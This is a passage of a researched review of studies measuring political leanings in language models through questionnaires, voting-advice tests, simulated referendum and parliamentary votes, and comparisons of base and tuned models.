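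Chance variation is too small to explain the left-libertarian placement. Weber and colleagues gave the test to a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 100 times. Its average position was (−6.59, −6.07), with standard deviations of 0.78 and 0.73, so the average was more than eight standard deviations from the centre on both axes. A single run is enough to identify the quarter of the chart under one fixed prompt, but not to measure how the position changes with the prompt.

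### The Political Compass as an instrument

The test itself has problems, even when a model's answers are stable. The test's makers have not published its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and comparing the resulting coordinates. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about restricting monopolies, affects neither. Each economic proposition can move the result by 1.11 points on average and each social one by 0.47, so changing a few economic answers can noticeably shift a respondent's position.

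The social propositions are also unbalanced. Agreement moves the score in one direction for 31 of the 43 and in the opposite direction for the other 12. Most of the 31 are traditional or authoritarian statements, such as support for the death penalty. When Debevc and colleagues used a chat version of the test, one of their prompts told models to accept each statement's premise, and it moved all 12 model variants towards the authoritarian end.

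A habit of agreeing should therefore have pushed ChatGPT away from the libertarian result that Hartmann and colleagues reported. This is further evidence that such a habit does not explain both their German and their Political Compass findings. A habit of disagreeing could still have contributed to the Political Compass finding. GPT-3.5 disagreed with about 64% of the propositions in the 100 repeats by Weber and colleagues. But a respondent with libertarian views would disagree with many of them anyway, so this figure alone is not enough to distinguish a habit of disagreeing from a political lean.

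The centre of the chart is hard to interpret too. Debevc and colleagues point out that random answers average to the exact centre, and their smallest model scored near it because its choices had no consistent political direction. The centre also isn't the position of an average voter, because the propositions have hardly changed since 2001, while public opinion differs between countries and over time.

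The test may also exaggerate a model's distance from the centre. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), a study of Swiss questionnaires and referendums, cites Fujimoto and Takemoto (2023) among its evidence that the test exaggerates political bias compared with measures based on political theory. Fujimoto and Takemoto asked a later GPT-3.5 model each question 20 times and used its most common answer. Röttger and colleagues list that result as roughly (−3, −5), compared with (−7, −5) for Hartmann and colleagues. Both the model and the prompt differed, so the comparison does not show which of them made the later result less left-wing.

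### Wording and the choice of model

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the wording matters. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, they ran nearly 2,700 tests on four small open models, using the ten phrasings from Röttger and colleagues. Technical settings, such as how much randomness the model uses when generating text, made little difference. The phrasing often shifted the scores significantly, and so did further training, even on texts with no political content. Training on non-political texts should not affect a test of political views, so this result casts doubt on what the scores measure.

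Debevc and colleagues varied more features at once, testing eight models from the Gemma and Qwen families under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other details. Changing the language often moved the position by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but the larger models still came out left-libertarian on average. The largest Gemma model had a clear but inconsistent lean, with 71% of its economic answers leaning left and 70% of its social answers leaning libertarian, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

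Other studies found that the overall pattern holds even when individual answers change. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions under several prompt wordings. Smaller models sometimes changed their votes, while GPT-3.5 was highly stable, and the ideological ranking held throughout. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. Their main conclusions largely held when they changed the wording or removed instructions to play a role such as a voter or a legislator.

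In the most reassuring result, from Sakhawat and colleagues (2026), the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation and phrasing less than 2%, according to Barmettler. Kamal and colleagues looked at variation within each model, so their work is compatible with this result. If models differ widely from one another, phrasing can explain a small share of the total variation and still noticeably change any one model's results. Hartmann and colleagues tested a single chatbot, so we can't use the 90% figure to judge how precise their scores are.

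## Have later tests found the same lean, and where might it come from?

Around the same time as Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte's study, two other groups gave ChatGPT political tests and repeated them many times. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, asked it the Political Compass questions 100 times in random order. They compared its ordinary answers with those it gave when told to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, and found a clear lean towards the Democrats. They found similar leans towards Lula in Brazil and Labour in the UK. Jérôme Rutinowski's team in Dortmund used the Political Compass test and questionnaires on the politics of the G7 countries. Every compass run ended in the left-libertarian quarter, according to TU Dortmund University's *ChatGPT Shows Tendencies Towards Progressive Political Views*.

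### The Wahl-O-Mat with newer models

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), in *GermanPartiesQA*, extended the Wahl-O-Mat test from one election to eleven, using 418 statements from ten state elections and one federal election. In May 2024 they put each statement ten times, in German, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. They used a separate prompt for each statement so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and both Anthropic models came closest to the Greens, while both Cohere models came closest to the SPD. All six were furthest from the AfD.

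Shortly before the February 2025 federal election, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues gave that year's 38 statements to GPT-4o and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025). They ran the test five times and also had the models choose which statements should count double. Some models gave an opinion only after extra prompting. GPT-4o's answers were closest to Die Linke's positions, DeepSeek V3's to the SPD's (86.3%) and the smaller DeepSeek model's to the Greens' (73.6%).

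| Model and date of test | Statements | Runs | Greens | Die Linke | SPD | CDU/CSU | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, December 2022 | 38 | 1 (main run) | 72.4% | 67.1% | 64.5% | 55.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-3.5, May 2024 | 418 | 10 | 63.5% | 58.8% | 61.6% | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 418 | 10 | 73.5% | 67.3% | 70.4% | 50.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o, February 2025 | 38 | 5 | 79.6% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 47.5% | 26.9% |

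The tests' methods differ too much to treat the lean's apparent fall and later rise in the table as a trend. Batzner and colleagues counted refusals as "neutral", which narrows the gaps between parties, so GPT-3.5's narrower gap between the Greens and the AfD may only mean that it refused more often. In the 2025 test, double weighting could raise a party's score without any change in the answers. The statements also differed. These differences may explain why GPT-4o's gap between the Greens and the AfD is 37 percentage points in one test and 53 in the other.

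The three left-leaning parties finish ahead of the CDU/CSU and the AfD in every row, which matches the most reliable part of the 2023 result. The order among the three remains uncertain. In 2025 Die Linke led the Greens by 1.1 points, but its score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across the five runs. Batzner and colleagues report deviations of at most 1.4 points and conclude that the models chose their answers consistently. That conclusion is too strong, because individual answers can change while the total stays stable.

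Batzner and colleagues also showed that identifying the user in the prompt can easily change the result. When the prompt introduced the user as Friedrich Merz, then leader of the CDU/CSU in parliament, GPT-3.5's agreement with his party rose from 54.7% to 63.4%, its highest score with any party. When the prompt introduced the user as Alice Weidel of the AfD, the model's agreement with the AfD rose to only 54.6%, well below its 63% with the CDU/CSU and the FDP. The scores in the table come from prompts that contained no information about the user's politics.

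A model's size may also affect how far left it leans. Exler and colleagues calculated a left-right score for several open models, which anyone can download. They had already converted each model's agreement scores into parliamentary seats, and they averaged the positions of those seats. On their scale, 0% is the centre and 100% would mean Die Linke held every seat. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, averaged 9% to the left. Models with 32 billion averaged 14%, and larger ones 22%.

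These percentages are not agreement scores. The scale follows the seating order in parliament, which puts the Greens exactly in the centre, so agreement with the Greens does not count as left-wing. The largest models all came from Meta's Llama family, so the sample is too small to separate size from other features of those models. Peng and colleagues (2026), cited by Barmettler, found that size did not predict a model's political position.

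At least one model is an exception to the lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. Grok, from the US company xAI, averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much that this average did not differ significantly from zero.

### From opinions to votes

Most of these tests collect a model's opinions on short statements. Barmettler tested whether such opinions predict how a model votes on an actual proposal.

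The first part of the study used Smartvote, the Swiss voting advice application. Barmettler gave it to 72 models between January 2025 and March 2026 and compared the 66 that answered enough of the questions with 184 members of the Swiss National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, who had answered the same questionnaire. Barmettler calculated a political map from the politicians' answers alone and added the models afterwards, which avoids the main problem with the 2023 party maps. All 66 models clustered to the left of the average member. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats (SP) and the Greens, and least with the right-wing SVP. Chinese and Western models did not differ detectably.

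For the second part, Barmettler asked nine flagship models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to vote on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version, each model read the German summary from the official voters' booklet and had to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight models. Barmettler then compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations.

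On the referendums, the models agreed most with Die Mitte and the Swiss FDP, parties of the centre and centre-right. Their agreement with the SP was 22 percentage points lower than with Die Mitte, whereas on Smartvote it had been 4 points higher. Between the two tests, agreement with the SP fell by 37 points and with the FDP by only 6. Some of the fall comes from having two possible answers instead of four, so the change in the order of the parties is better evidence than the size of the drop. Claude was an exception, coming closest to the centrist Green Liberals in both tests.

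Barmettler favors the explanation that a general principle is easier to support than a specific bill with costs. Left-wing parties recommended change more often than the others, so a model that rejects more proposals when given the details will look less left-wing. Grok and Mistral fit this description very well. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The other six models voted yes about half the time, so a general tendency to vote no cannot explain their results.

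Another possible explanation for the shift is that the models remembered the referendum results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the real outcome in 47 of 48 referendums, and its training text probably included news of many of the results. A model that repeats the outcomes will agree with each party exactly as often as that party was on the winning side, so if the centrist parties usually won, recall alone would make the model look centrist. This contradicts Barmettler's argument that even perfect recall could not explain the shift because a remembered outcome doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. Barmettler also compared referendums held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in matches, but the two models reported in detail had only eight later votes each.

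*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* found a left-wing lean in a larger test, in which models voted on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. In all three countries, the models sided most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones, so concrete proposals do not always produce centrist votes. The models were older and mostly smaller than Barmettler's, which may explain some of the difference. A tendency to vote "for" could also contribute, since it would favour whichever parties support the most motions.

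The Dutch results from this test resemble ChatGPT's StemWijzer answers, which were more clearly left-wing than libertarian. On economic questions, the models were close to the joint GroenLinks-PvdA list and to D66. On social and cultural questions, they were closer to the Christian democratic CDA than to GroenLinks-PvdA.

Together, these studies weaken the case for inferring a model's behaviour from its questionnaire answers. Although a high agreement score with the Greens is a fair guide to how a model will answer another questionnaire, it is weak evidence of how the model "would have voted", because the models in Barmettler's study changed sides when the task changed. That study tested only eight models, though, which is too few to rule out that a model's questionnaire position has some bearing on its votes.

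### Advising voters

People may also ask a chatbot which party *they* should vote for. To answer, the model needs accurate information about the parties' positions and has to match them to the user's. Its own answers to political statements are a poor indicator of how well it does this.

The parliamentary voting study found that GPT-3.5 was less likely to support a Dutch motion when the prompt attributed it to the PVV. However, when the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots before the October 2025 election, they often recommended that party. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot.

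The authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok the preferences of 1,500 fictitious voters and asked for the three best parties, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). The PVV came first for about 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA for about 25%, as reported in DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). These shares depend on which voters the authority invented, so they do not prove an error by themselves. The chatbots also almost never put parties such as the CDA first, even for profiles that matched those parties' positions exactly, which is better evidence of error. They favoured one prominent party on each side, and a left-right score would largely not show this.

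The authority urged voters not to use chatbots for this purpose and asked providers to prevent it. Members of the Dutch parliament later asked about the test in written questions. In its reply, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government said it was looking into whether it should help safeguard the reliability and transparency of AI voting aids.

Atkinson and Saproza's *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) instead used survey answers from 6,022 real German voters who had voted in 2025. The answers covered their views on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash only these answers and had it recommend a party to each voter. For comparison, they calculated which party was closest to each voter, using experts' ratings of the parties' positions and giving more weight to the issues the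 voter cared about.

Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of the voters, compared with 19% under the standard calculation. It recommended Die Linke to 2% instead of 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to voters the calculation had matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP, so Gemini usually chose a different party on the same side of politics. The two methods agreed for just under 70% of voters.

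The advice was still useful by the researchers' measure. For just over half of the voters, Gemini's choice was closer to their views on the three issues than the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it was further away. People with little interest in politics gained the most. But three issues cover only a small part of what matters in an election, and calculations based on experts' ratings are only one way to match voters with parties.

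Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training text, or that Gemini places the parties differently from the experts. Chatbots often get party positions wrong. Dormuth and colleagues asked Wahl.Chat, a German voting tool built on an OpenAI model, where five parties stood on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements. Its answers differed from the parties' own in 25% of cases, even though it draws on their manifestos. A second tool was wrong more than half the time.

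### Possible causes

Hartmann and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT's lean might come from the text it learned from, the human feedback in its later training, or filters on its content, but they did not test any of these. Rutinowski suspected the text, because he thought online sources were more often progressive than conservative. But as he told TU Dortmund University, the training data were not public, so he could not check.

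Researchers can separate the effects of the training text from those of later training by comparing two versions of the same model. The base model is the version before RLHF and instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions. A lean in the base model probably comes from the text, and one that appears only afterwards probably comes from the later training.

Several comparisons suggest that the lean comes from training done after the base model is built. Barmettler cites Faulborn and colleagues (2025) and Potter and colleagues (2024), who found that base models started near the centre and moved left after instruction tuning. Barmettler also cites Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that RLHF shifted models' opinions towards those of liberal, higher-income groups. That study is the most relevant to ChatGPT because it included older OpenAI models.

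Other results are less clear. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo models. Tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions, but it reversed the lean on a few, such as one about stay-at-home parenting. The study also found that "yes" and "no" are usually not among a base model's ten most likely next words, which makes base models hard to test with a questionnaire. A base model that answers more or less at random will land near the centre, so a move to the left after tuning may partly mean that the model has learned to answer the question.

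Tuning also seems to produce more neutral answers. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), their share rose from 3% to 22% for a Gemma model, from 0% to 11% for a Llama model and from 5% to 16% for a Qwen model. ChatGPT's many neutral answers on the party questionnaires may also come from tuning. If so, tuning could both create a lean and make it look smaller on the Wahl-O-Mat.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) also traces bias to the later training, but it studied which country a model favours in international disputes, and a left-right lean may have a different cause.

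The training text remains a plausible source. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined the data behind three families of open models and found 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically slanted content in the pre-training data as in the post-training data. Barmettler argues that the text is not the cause, because Chinese and Western models give such similar answers in German. But Chinese and Western developers may have used much of the same German text, which would also make the answers similar.

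There is less evidence on content filters. Gemini's refusal rate on the Swiss referendums fell from 98% to 13% when Barmettler supplied the full booklet instead of the summary, so small changes in a prompt can determine whether the model answers. A filter would create a political lean only if it blocked one side's answers more often than the other's.

Developers are in the best position to find out where the lean comes from, because they have every intermediate version of their models and can test each one. Outside researchers can do this only with open models. OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in 2025. If a company ran this kind of evaluation after each stage of training and released the results, it would help to identify the cause.
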